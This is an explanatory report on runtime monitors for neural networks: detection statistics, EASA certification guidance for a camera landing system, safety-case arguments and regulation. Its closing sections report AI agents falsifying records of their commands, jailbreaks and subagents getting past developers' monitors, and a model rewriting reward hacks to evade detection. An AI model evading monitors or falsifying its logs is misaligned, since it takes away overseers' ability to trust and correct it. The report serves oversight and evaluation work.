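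Combining signals carelessly can make a monitor worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured how well different signals detected its errors. The AUROC was 0.923 for softmax, 0.822 for a simple activation distance, and 0.881 for a combination of softmax, entropy and distance. (Entropy measures how evenly the softmax values are spread over the classes.) With thresholds set to keep errors below 5% of accepted predictions, entropy alone and the combination had the same safety gain, about 5.3% of all images, but the availability cost was 9.8% for entropy and 14.1% for the combination. The test used one network, clean images and a cruder distance than CANARY's, but the result is consistent with a remark in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) that elaborate scores rarely beat simple confidence at detecting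 errors.

The evidence for internal features is stronger for object detectors, which must also locate objects and decide whether any are present. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, trained two estimators to predict which of a detector's boxes were wrong. One used the detector's outputs and the position and size of each box, and the other also used internal features. Internal features improved the overall ranking in 15 of 16 conditions. They helped identify boxes on empty background, duplicate boxes and badly placed boxes in all 16, but wrong class labels in only two. A runway detector has only one class, so its wrong boxes are of the kinds that internal features helped identify. The study scored only predicted boxes, so it gives no evidence about missed objects.

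Language models show a similar pattern to classifiers when the task is to detect wrong answers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion weights 500 trivia questions. In the five largest models, the model's confidence in its generated answer detected errors better than the best activation probe. In the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. However, a probe can warn of an error before the model writes anything, with an AUROC of 0.630 in the same model. The models are small by current standards, and trivia errors differ from the deliberate misbehaviour that developers also use probes to detect.

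### When errors are rare

The runway detector was wrong on one image in five. A system fit for landing would have to be wrong far less often, and its alarms would then mean something different. If p is the share of predictions that are wrong, d the share of errors that the monitor detects, and f its false alarm rate on correct predictions, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

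Suppose the network makes an error on one frame in 10,000, and the monitor detects 90% of errors with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million frames, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 errors and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 correct predictions. Only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Showing that a false alarm rate is this low takes a large test. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a driving monitor that caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. However, a monitor that raises false alarms in 3% of normal scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 100. Ruling out a rate above 0.009% with 95% confidence would take about 33,000 independent correct predictions without a false alarm. Consecutive video frames are far from independent,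 so a test on video would need more frames than that.

A monitor's false alarm rate can also change after the test. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that operate computers. The monitor's false alarm rate tripled when its developers applied it to an agent that planned with a more advanced model.

The driving experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how rare events affect the three safety measures. In a second evaluation, they counted only missed objects in a danger zone ahead of the car, which occurred in about 0.5% of images. A neural-network monitor had a safety gain of 0.48% and an availability cost of 77%, or 160 needless rejections for each hazard it caught. Their own monitor had an availability cost of only 3.2% but a safety gain of zero, although they present it as able to protect the system.

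### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

A low share of real alarms does not make a monitor useless, because a missed error may be much worse than a needless rejection. If catching an error saves L and a false alarm costs C, acting on the alarms pays when

f < (p / (1 − p)) × d × (L / C)

In the example with one error in 10,000 frames, L must be at least 111 times C. That is likely if a rejection means discarding one camera reading, but less certain if it means breaking off an approach.

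*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied a break-even rule of this form to simulated robot arms. Here L is the time saved by stopping a failing attempt early, and C is the time lost by resetting the robot and starting again. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could tolerate a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. The paper tested monitors that read the controller's hidden activations and simpler ones that tracked the arm's movements. The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons based on standard measures of detection and timing, but when judged by net time saved, they did no better than never intervening in all 15 comparisons. A landing error is far more serious than lost time, so an aircraft monitor could tolerate more false alarms per error caught.

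The value of an alarm also depends on what the system does in response. In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 contained a moment when continuing from the same state would probably have succeeded. Adding a scripted recovery movement raised that number to 34. In other conditions, the same movement made success less likely.

A system can use a doubtful prediction more cautiously instead of rejecting it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, did this for a simulated car that follows another vehicle. Their method learns which true distances and lane positions could have produced a given camera estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. In 45 scenarios where the original system had been unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33, and these took 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned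 range did not always contain the true state. The 2.8% comes only from scenarios that needed correcting, so it does not measure how much the method slows a car that was already driving safely.

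## What European aviation guidance asks to be monitored

The developer of a landing network and its monitors has to convince EASA that they are safe enough before they can fly on a certified aircraft in the European Union. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), sets out what EASA expects such an applicant to show. The paper consists mainly of numbered objectives, many with an "anticipated means of compliance", which is EASA's early view of how an applicant could meet the objective. One of the paper's use cases is a visual landing guidance system.

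EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, it can also choose and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it. Level 2 is split into cooperation (2A), where the system follows a fixed division of tasks, and collaboration (2B), where the person and the system pursue a common goal, share their understanding of the situation and can divide the tasks differently as they go. EASA's examples are an assistant that automatically configures the aircraft for landing (2A) and a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with a single human pilot (2B).

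### Learning assurance

EASA accepts that the usual method of checking software against written requirements needs major changes for a component that learns its behaviour from data, and it proposes an extension called learning assurance. The applicant must show, through planned and systematic work, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained component must then perform as required, generalise to new data and remain robust. Much of the evidence concerns the training and test data, which should be correct, complete and representative.

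EASA wants to open the "AI black box" as much as practicable, but acknowledges that a neural network's inner design may still not be transparent enough. It therefore adds objectives on explainability for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and help show that the model has no unintended behaviours. Under EXP-03, the applicant chooses and documents the methods. EASA's examples for image networks include finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network, and visualising its activations. Engineers would mainly use these methods during development or after a flight, although EASA allows applicants to reuse them for explanations to pilots.

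EASA also limits how critical a machine-learning component may be. Aviation engineers give each component a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Because experience is limited, EASA said it would initially accept models trained on labelled data only at level C or below. The limit for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, is level D. K-SVD learns the OOMS detector's atoms from unlabelled activation vectors, so if EASA counted it as unsupervised learning, the detector would be limited to level D even when it monitored a network approved at level C.

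Adding a monitor does not lower the assurance level required of the network either. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower level if an independent component protects against its failures. Issue 2 does not allow this reduction for items inside an "AI/ML constituent", EASA's term for the part of a system that contains the trained model.

### The objectives on inputs, outputs and confidence

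The objectives on runtime monitoring follow those on explainability. The last column gives possible ways for a landing system to meet them. These examples are not from EASA.

| Objective | What the applicant should show | Possible method for a landing system |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | The system indicates its confidence in each output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | A standard deviation for each corner |
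| EXP-05 | The system checks that inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | Limits on position, plus image statistics |
| EXP-06 | The system checks that outputs stay within specified performance limits | A test of whether the corners fit a real runway |
| EXP-07 | The system checks that confidence stays at the specified level | Rejection of corners with a large standard deviation |
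| EXP-18 | Training and instructions tell the user how to handle the results of ODD and confidence monitoring | A procedure for alarms during the approach |
| EXP-19 | The user learns of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them | An alert early enough to break off the landing |

The words "range and distribution" mean that EXP-05 requires more than a list of limits. Limits on position cannot detect a dirty lens, so an applicant would also need something like the image statistics that Torens and colleagues used.

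EXP-06 is harder to meet because the system cannot directly measure its own error in flight. An applicant would have to use an indirect check, such as the geometric test or a second sensor, and show how closely that check follows the real error.

None of these objectives specifies how many errors a monitor must catch or how many false alarms it may raise. The three monitors in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment together caught just under half of the detector's errors. Monitors like these could provide the functions that the objectives describe, but the applicant's safety assessment would still have to show that the remaining errors are acceptable. The objectives don't specify methods either, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to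 meet such objectives.

The two objectives for users would also limit how an applicant could present alarms. No workable procedure could require a pilot to respond to a false alarm every few seconds, so the system would have to combine results from many images before alerting anyone. EASA also advises concise explanations when time is short. A pilot close to the ground may need to know only that the position estimate is unreliable. The OOMS detector's list of missing runway features would be more useful to engineers after the flight.

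If an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives on learning assurance and explainability, EASA allows an extra layer called safety risk mitigation. One way to provide it is a runtime assurance loop, which monitors the trained component's output in real time, shuts the AI function off when necessary and recovers through a traditional backup system. EASA adds that the protective layer may have to meet requirements for independence from the AI/ML constituent.

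### What EASA means by situation representation

The term "situation representation" comes from a different part of the paper, on human factors. Under Objective HF-01, the applicant should design a system that can build "its own individual situation representation". EASA describes this representation as the machine equivalent of situation awareness, and says it chose the term to avoid personifying AI.

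By EASA's definition, the system collects information about the state of the environment, the end user and the system itself, then processes it to enable "extrapolation of a target status in the near future". These steps resemble the usual account of a pilot's situation awareness, in which the pilot notices what is happening, understands it and anticipates what will happen next.

To meet HF-01, the applicant should give the system access to the relevant parameters for long enough to form an accurate representation, and enough computing power to process the data within a time the user would accept. The parameters that EASA describes as "to be monitored" are data about the environment and the system in operation. Neither the definition nor the means of compliance mentions a neural network's activations.

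HF-01 is one of nine objectives on human-AI teaming, HF-01 to HF-09. EASA states that they apply to collaborating systems, meaning Level 2B, and that it wrote them with a "holistic support system (system of systems)" in mind. The other objectives in the group show how such a system would use its representation:

- **HF-03** asks for a system that supports shared situation awareness. The person and the system gather, exchange and interpret information until they have a common understanding. This shared understanding should reflect the user's own, and the system should be able to change its individual understanding at the user's request.
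- **HF-05** concerns complex situations in normal operation, such as a difficult approach under a high workload. The system should recognise a poor strategy and argue for a better one, and a companion objective requires it to act on the user's rejection of a proposal. To do this, it monitors the situation and the user's actions, and works out what those actions will lead to.
- **HF-07** asks the system to detect poor decisions by the user when time is short. It could recognise such moments from the phase of flight, from how quickly the user is operating the system, or from stress in the user's voice.

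Under HF-05, the system monitors the situation and the person. EASA does not ask anyone to monitor the system's representation of the situation. EASA also writes in HF-05 that the system's reasons can serve as operational explainability "per Objective EXP-05", but EXP-05 is about checking inputs against the ODD, so the reference looks like a numbering error.

### The dispute over activations

Valentin and colleagues (2026) read the guidance differently, as identifying three targets for runtime monitoring: the input (EXP-05), the output (EXP-06 and EXP-07) and the model's internal situation representation (HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05). They take the third to mean the features that a network computes between its input and its output. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that EASA's learning-assurance guidance requires systems to "build and monitor" their own situation representation.

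This list of three targets is Valentin and colleagues' interpretation. EASA's section on runtime monitoring covers inputs, outputs and confidence. The objectives that Valentin and colleagues cite for the third target belong to human factors, not learning assurance.

There is still a reasonable argument for their reading. When a neural network interprets a scene, its interpretation exists as activations before it becomes an output. HF-01 calls for an accurate representation, but correct outputs on test images cannot prove that the network has one, because it may be relying on a quirk of the simulator. An applicant who had to demonstrate accuracy would therefore have good reason to inspect the activations, and to keep checking them in flight, where a representation that was accurate in testing could still fail. Valentin and colleagues also make a more modest claim in the body of their paper,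 treating the internal representation as "a proxy" of the situation representation.

HF-06, which they do not cite, would support them better than HF-05. Under HF-06, the system should identify and explain the problem in abnormal situations, such as a system failure or extreme weather. This includes being able to detect whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output, or is relying on unreliable information. The last two possibilities are close to the question of whether the network or the image is at fault. Activations could help answer that question, especially when combined with a check on the input. But EASA leaves the choice of method open, and HF-06 also applies only to collaborating systems.

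The case against their reading is stronger. A camera network that locates runway corners has little in common with a virtual co-pilot. On its own, it would be part of a Level 1 or Level 2A system, and HF-01 does not apply to those levels. It could be a component of a Level 2B system, but HF-01 would then apply to the whole system, which would also need information from other sensors and the pilot.

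The landing network's activations also fit only part of the definition. They encode a small part of the environment at a single moment, because the network processes one cropped image at a time. Apart from the coloured block that indicates which runway to locate, the network receives no data about the state of the aircraft's systems or the pilot, and it does not predict what will happen next.

Other parts of a landing system fit the definition better. A Kalman filter that merges camera estimates with other measurements continuously estimates the aircraft's position and speed, and can project both forward. By combining such a filter with data about the pilot and the aircraft's systems, an applicant could meet much of HF-01 without a neural network. EASA's definition describes what information the system should have and what it should be able to predict, but doesn't specify how the system stores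 that information.

The text therefore supports a narrower claim than Valentin and colleagues make. Activations may help a larger system build its situation representation, and inspecting them may help show that the representation is accurate. Issue 2 does not list activations as a third monitoring target or require an applicant to monitor them in flight.

### Where internal evidence fits in the guidance

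Internal monitoring can still be useful under other objectives, and it best matches EXP-02 and EXP-03. Valentin and colleagues interpret each atom by looking at the image patches that activate it most strongly, which is very close to one of the methods EASA lists. They also try to separate runway features from the style of each image source, which addresses EASA's aim of detecting bias. An applicant could present this work as development evidence without relying on HF-01, although the lack of an ablation test would weaken that evidence.

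EXP-04 and EXP-07 do not rule out computing a confidence score for use in flight from activations. EASA wants the score to be based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty, but does not say which part of the network it should come from. The OOMS detector already produces a probability for each image, but before using it as the confidence score, an applicant would have to test it against the network's actual errors, not only against crops without a runway.

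An internal monitor fits less naturally under safety risk mitigation. EASA's example is an output monitor, and an internal monitor would have difficulty meeting a strict independence requirement because it uses activations from the network it is checking. The applicant could pair an internal monitor with a separate sensor and base the claim of independence on the sensor.

A monitor that identifies missing features could also help with the failure diagnosis described in Objective HF-31, if engineers had shown that the features' names were accurate. Under this objective, a system should be able to diagnose a failure and give the user the relevant information, including what went wrong and why. The objective is outside the teaming section, so that section's restriction to Level 2B does not apply.

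### Changes since 2024 and what is binding

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. EASA (2026), in a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, gives the dates of the main documents:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance, not binding |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications, not yet binding |
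| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance, not binding |
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Binding law, with duties that take effect in stages |

The AI Act affects aviation mainly through aviation rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Those requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, include human oversight, robustness and logging. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section, and intends the proposal to create a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation.

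The NPA is a general framework. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also lists explainability, safety risk mitigation and human oversight, and quotes EASA as saying that a second NPA will link the framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA planned to publish that NPA in 2026, but its September paper does not list it among the recent documents.

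These descriptions suggest that explainability and protective monitoring remain part of EASA's approach. They do not mention situation representation or activation monitoring, but they are too general to show how the detailed specifications treat either subject. In its similarly broad September paper, EASA encourages authorities to ask how a developer will detect "performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour" after deployment. It defines transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. Internal monitoring could help an applicant meet either expectation, but EASA does not call for it in either case.

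Proposed Issue 03 widens the guidance to systems that work with little or no human involvement. EASA says it adds Level 3, called advanced automation, along with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge). The consultation closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA still called the document a proposed issue in its September paper.

A blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the draft's opening chapters. It reports that EASA still distinguishes explanations for users from explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators. Level 2B still involves shared situation awareness, the setting in which Issue 2 introduced the term "situation representation". For some Level 3 systems, the draft describes an independent "operational oversight system" that takes over the role of a watchful person. This would be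 a kind of runtime monitor, but the independence requirement would again make it hard to rely solely on a monitor that reads the main network's activations. The post does not cover the detailed objectives, so it is weak evidence on whether EASA has changed HF-01.

According to the post, the draft could also allow a reduction of one assurance level for a system that makes operations safer overall, within strict limits and with the approval of an EASA board. An applicant might try to support such a case with a runtime monitor's results, but would have to show that the whole operation becomes safer, not just that the monitor has a high AUROC.

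For now, an applicant has to meet the existing aviation rules, and EASA describes safety and security assessments as mandatory practice that AI does not change in principle. The concept papers can also gain force in a single certification project if EASA refers to them in a Certification Review Item, which records how it will handle a particular issue in that project. If EASA applied HF-01 to a virtual co-pilot this way, the applicant would have to agree with the agency on what counts as a situation representation and what evidence would show that the system has one.

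## What a monitor's record can prove to a regulator

Applicants for approval usually present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe its three parts in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. The main claim depends on smaller claims.

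### A safety case for the landing system

For a camera landing system, the main claim could be that, on approaches inside its ODD, it gives the aircraft a dangerously wrong position no more often than some stated rate. Five smaller claims would support it:

1. The network locates the runway from runway features, not from quirks of its training images.
2. Dangerous errors are rare, and the monitor rejects all but a known share of them.
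3. After a rejection, the aircraft has a safe alternative, such as another source of position or breaking off the approach.
4. The error rate and the monitor's miss rate stay as low in service as they were in testing.
5. After an incident, investigators can find the cause and engineers can correct it.

An internal monitor can provide evidence for every claim except the third, but each kind of evidence depends on something the applicant has to show first.

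| Evidence | Stage | Claim | What the applicant must show first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features the network relies on | Before approval | 1 | Which features ought to matter, and that the dictionary of atoms covers them |
| Accept or reject decision for each prediction | In operation | 2 | The monitor's miss rate on the network's own errors |
| Changes in the alarm rate | After deployment | 4 | That alarms follow errors, and still do after retraining |
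| Stored activations | After an incident | 5 | That the features have the right names and affect the output |

### Features the network relies on

Valentin and colleagues estimate that 82% of their landing network's reliance is on content atoms. To use such a figure for claim 1, an applicant would need, before anyone inspects the atoms, to list the features that ought to matter. Otherwise, engineers could look at whatever the network has learned and find a reason to call it relevant. The list might include the runway's edges, its threshold markings and the large crosses that mark a closed runway.

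The applicant would then have to show that the dictionary covers the list. A test would check, for each listed feature, whether an atom or a small group of atoms separates images with the feature from images without it. An ablation test would show whether those atoms affect the predicted corners. The share of variance that the atoms explain cannot show that the dictionary covers rare features such as closure markings.

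Valentin and colleagues describe their checks as necessary conditions. A regulator would have good reason to refuse approval to a network that relied mostly on style, but a network that passes the checks can still be inaccurate, as the weaker of their two networks was. This kind of evidence therefore cannot establish the error rate in claim 2. It also applies only to the weights that were analysed, so the applicant would have to repeat the analysis after retraining.

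### The miss rate and the aviation target

In operation, the monitor logs whether it accepted or rejected each prediction. The log shows how many predictions the monitor rejected but not how many errors it accepted, because an accepted error looks the same in the log as an accepted correct prediction. Measuring the miss rate, the share of errors the monitor accepts, requires testing it on inputs whose correct answers are known.

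If a monitor misses a share m of all errors, the chance that it misses none of n independent errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect test:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A monitor that catches all 300 errors in a test has a miss rate of at most about 0.99%, with 95% confidence. If it misses three of the 300, the bound rises to about 2.6%.

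The 300 cases have to be errors made by the network. A network that is wrong on one image in five produces 300 errors in about 1,500 images, but one that is wrong on one image in 10,000 would take about 3 million images to produce as many. The errors also have to be independent. If all 300 came from three approaches, with the same mistake repeated from frame to frame, the test would in effect have only three cases, and the bound would be 63%.

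The rate at which dangerous errors get past the monitor is

rate of accepted errors = e × m

where e is the number of dangerous errors the network makes per flight hour. Suppose that e is one in 1,000 hours and, pessimistically, that every accepted error causes a catastrophe. The target for large passenger aircraft is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour.

| Miss rate | Accepted errors per flight hour | Multiple of the target |
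|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 |
| 52% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 520,000 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

The three monitors in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment together missed 52% of the detector's errors. A monitor with that miss rate only about halves the hazard, which needs to fall by a factor of a million. If a monitor caught all 300 errors in a test, that would support a claim that it misses at most 1% of errors, but a 1% miss rate would still leave the hazard rate 10,000 times too high. Demonstrating the required miss rate of one in a million would take about 3 million errors without a miss, and this network would need 3 billion flight hours to produce that many.

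A landing network does not have to meet the whole target alone if the pilot or another instrument can catch its errors. In this example, a 1% miss rate would be just enough for a less critical function that is allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours. The applicant would still have to measure e, and that measurement has its own uncertainty. If the upper bounds on e and m each hold with 95% confidence, the product of the bounds is an upper bound on e × m with at least 90% confidence.

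The multiplication is valid only if m is the miss rate on the errors the network actually makes. Suppose one in ten of the network's dangerous errors happens because the runway is missing from the crop, and the rest are misplaced corners on a visible runway. If a monitor misses 2% of the first kind and 60% of the second, its overall miss rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 60% = 54.2%. An applicant who tested it only on crops without a runway would use 2% and underestimate the rate of accepted errors by a factor of 27. The OOMS detector's published test has this limitation, so it provides no value of m.

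### Alarm rates after deployment

Once aircraft are in service, engineers can watch for changes in how often the monitor rejects predictions. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of measurement a safety performance indicator. It checks a lesser claim at runtime, which gives warning before a critical claim fails. In their example, the critical claim is that a self-driving car will not hit pedestrians, and the lesser claim is that it stays a metre away from them. If one car often breaks the lesser claim, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong. Engineers could similarly compare the rejection rates of landing monitors by aircraft, airport and season.

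The total alarm rate is a weak sign of a change in errors, because most alarms may be false. If d is the share of errors that the monitor detects and f its false alarm rate, the alarm rate per image is

A = pd + (1 − p)f

where p is the share of predictions that are wrong. With p = 0.1%, d = 50% and f = 1%, A is 1.05%. If the error rate doubles, A rises only to 1.10%, and it would take roughly 400,000 independent images to distinguish this reliably from chance. If the additional errors are of a kind that the monitor cannot detect, A does not rise at all.

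Retraining the network makes alarm rates hard to compare over time. The alarm rate might fall after an update because the network has improved, or because the monitor no longer fits the new activations. Engineers can tell which by running the old and new versions, each with its own monitor, on the same labelled images.

Flights where satellite navigation works can provide better evidence. On these flights, the system can compare each accepted camera position with the satellite position and record large differences, which are errors the monitor missed. Over many flights, these records could provide the real miss rate that claim 2 needs, at least for the conditions that occur on those flights.

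### Reconstructing an incident

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that logging can itself be a critical function, because investigators need the records after a failure. They describe the 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle. The record shows that the radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The laser sensor then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "unknown" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2. Because the classification kept changing, the car never calculated her path, although it had detected her for several seconds. Investigators could not have learned this from a record of the final braking commands alone.

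Those classifications were intermediate results with plain names. Activations are harder to interpret and take up more space than the input. The landing network computes about 98,000 activations per image before its last step. At two bytes each, they fill 197 kilobytes, compared with 151 kilobytes for the image itself. A three-minute approach at 30 images per second produces about 1.1 gigabytes of activations and 0.8 gigabytes of images.

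Storing the images is usually better than storing the activations. Investigators who have the images and the exact version of the weights can run the network again and recompute every activation. They can also see whether fog hid the threshold markings or the network failed to respond to clear ones, which they couldn't determine from the activations alone. Stored activations add evidence mainly when a hardware fault may have corrupted the calculation, since the recomputed values would then differ from the stored ones. A compromise is to keep the images and the eight atoms that the monitor found in each, since the atoms take up only about 170 kilobytes for the whole approach.

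After the Hugging Face break-in, the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' transcripts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they estimated about 10% of the agents' activity was missing. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that falsify the record of their commands and the results. Activations stored outside the agents' reach would be harder to falsify, but they would not record what a command did on another computer.

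### Independent safeguards instead of trust in the network

Bloomfield and Rushby would base the safety case on runtime assurance, using monitors they call guards, rather than on the network's features. Engineers build and assure these guards by conventional methods where possible. This reflects their "dependability" perspective, which assumes as little as possible about the AI component, whereas a "trustworthiness" perspective tries to assure the component itself.

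If a system runs for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without one. But engineers who are already 95% confident that the design contains no faults can use n hours of successful testing to justify confidence in the next 10n hours. A new aircraft type that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year would therefore need 10,000 hours of testing, and the first year's experience would then support the same confidence in the next year.

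That prior confidence must come from a detailed understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks. They acknowledge progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but call it "still some way from the understanding required for assurance". Nobody could be 95% confident that the network in the landing study has no faults, because its average test error is large enough to be dangerous. Engineers could be that confident in a short conventional program that compares two positions.

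The approach works best for problems like keeping an uninhabited aircraft inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the AI component does. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies a similar design to an aircraft that taxis along a runway's centreline using a neural network that processes camera images. Separately certified software monitors the network. If the network performs badly, the monitor switches to a second network that does better in those conditions, or to an assured fallback if neither is suitable. But the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position. Certification can show that the software applies its rules correctly, but someone still has to measure what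 share of the network's errors those rules miss.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept the main objection to relying on guards, which is that perception tasks often lack an independent check. A guard can easily check whether a planned movement is safe given the position of every obstacle, but those positions may come from another neural network. Simple guards, such as automatic emergency braking, avoid this problem but miss some hazards and intervene abruptly. Guards that use learned perception can respond earlier and more smoothly, but nobody can yet assure them to the level required.

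Using several different perception systems helps, but it is hard to say by how much. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Suppose instead that one use in 1,000 is difficult, each system fails on a tenth of the difficult cases, and neither fails otherwise. Each still fails once in 10,000 uses, but even if their failures within the difficult cases are independent, they fail together once in 100,000 uses, a thousand times as often as under full independence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to validate independence between failures, for much the same reason that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates.

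Landing is easier than driving in this respect because even a crude instrument can expose a large error. In the earlier example, the network placed an aircraft 4 kilometres from the runway about 440 metres too far back along the approach path, which on a 3-degree path is about 23 metres too high. A radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground with radio waves, could reveal the difference over level ground, even though every check of the network's inputs, outputs and consistency had accepted the prediction. Over hills, the guard would also need a terrain map, which the position error would make harder to use.

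In the kind of safety case Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, an internal monitor could catch additional errors and help engineers diagnose them, but the argument for a very low failure rate would have to depend on the altimeter or another source separate from the network.

### What the AI Act and US state laws require

A monitor's record could help meet three duties that the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform once on the market. None of these articles mentions internal activations. A log of accepted and rejected predictions would be relevant to Article 12, and changes in the alarm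 rate would be relevant to Article 72, whether the monitor reads inputs, outputs or activations.

These duties now start later than planned. The law firm Cooley reports that amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures. Those standards could still require records of internal signals. The landing system would meet these requirements through aviation rules, so the two dates do not apply to it directly.

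The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models covers the most capable models. Under the code, adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes activations where appropriate, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). This provision is about evaluating models and does not require developers to monitor activations while models are in operation.

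The US state laws on frontier AI focus on what developers disclose and how they manage risk. Charnock and colleagues quote the most relevant provisions of two of them:

- **California's SB 53** requires developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.
- **Illinois's SB 315** requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. It also requires an independent audit of compliance every year, starting in 2028.

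Neither provision mentions activations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer could describe its activation probes in documents like these, but the description would not establish the probes' miss rate. A compliance audit would not necessarily measure it either.

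### Outside tests of developers' monitors

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has proposed that outside evaluators check developers' claims about their monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six such claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect a model operating without its developer's authorisation, and that they can be trusted. The last claim matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A linear probe is too simple to have aims of its own, but it depends on activations from the model it is supposed to check.

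Early outside tests have found gaps in monitoring. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitors. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring missed the activity of subagents (agents started by other agents) and that basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic, but its monitors of written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A safety case has to include such gaps in its miss rate. If a monitor covers 99.9% of activity but dangerous behaviour occurs mainly in the other 0.1%, it will miss most of that behaviour, however accurate it is.

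Unlike a runway, a model may try to avoid detection, which also makes a bound from 300 test cases less reliable. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic test in which monitors used during training reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks. When a model could repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial, but it shows that the miss rate can depend on what the model knows about the monitor.

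The access that evaluators need depends on the claim they want to test:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Do monitors cover all activity? | Records of the model's use and the monitoring settings |
| Does a text monitor catch known misbehaviour? | A way to send it test transcripts |
| Does a probe catch known misbehaviour? | A way to run the model and read its activations |
| Does the model use the feature that the probe reads? | A way to change activations while the model runs |

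To answer the last two questions, someone with access to the model's weights has to run it on the evaluators' test cases. The evaluators can work on the developer's computers, or the developer can provide a service that returns the activations and accepts changes to them, so the evaluators do not need their own copy of the model. Apollo Research asks for both kinds of access and suggests isolated environments to protect the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that developers give specific reasons for any refusal.

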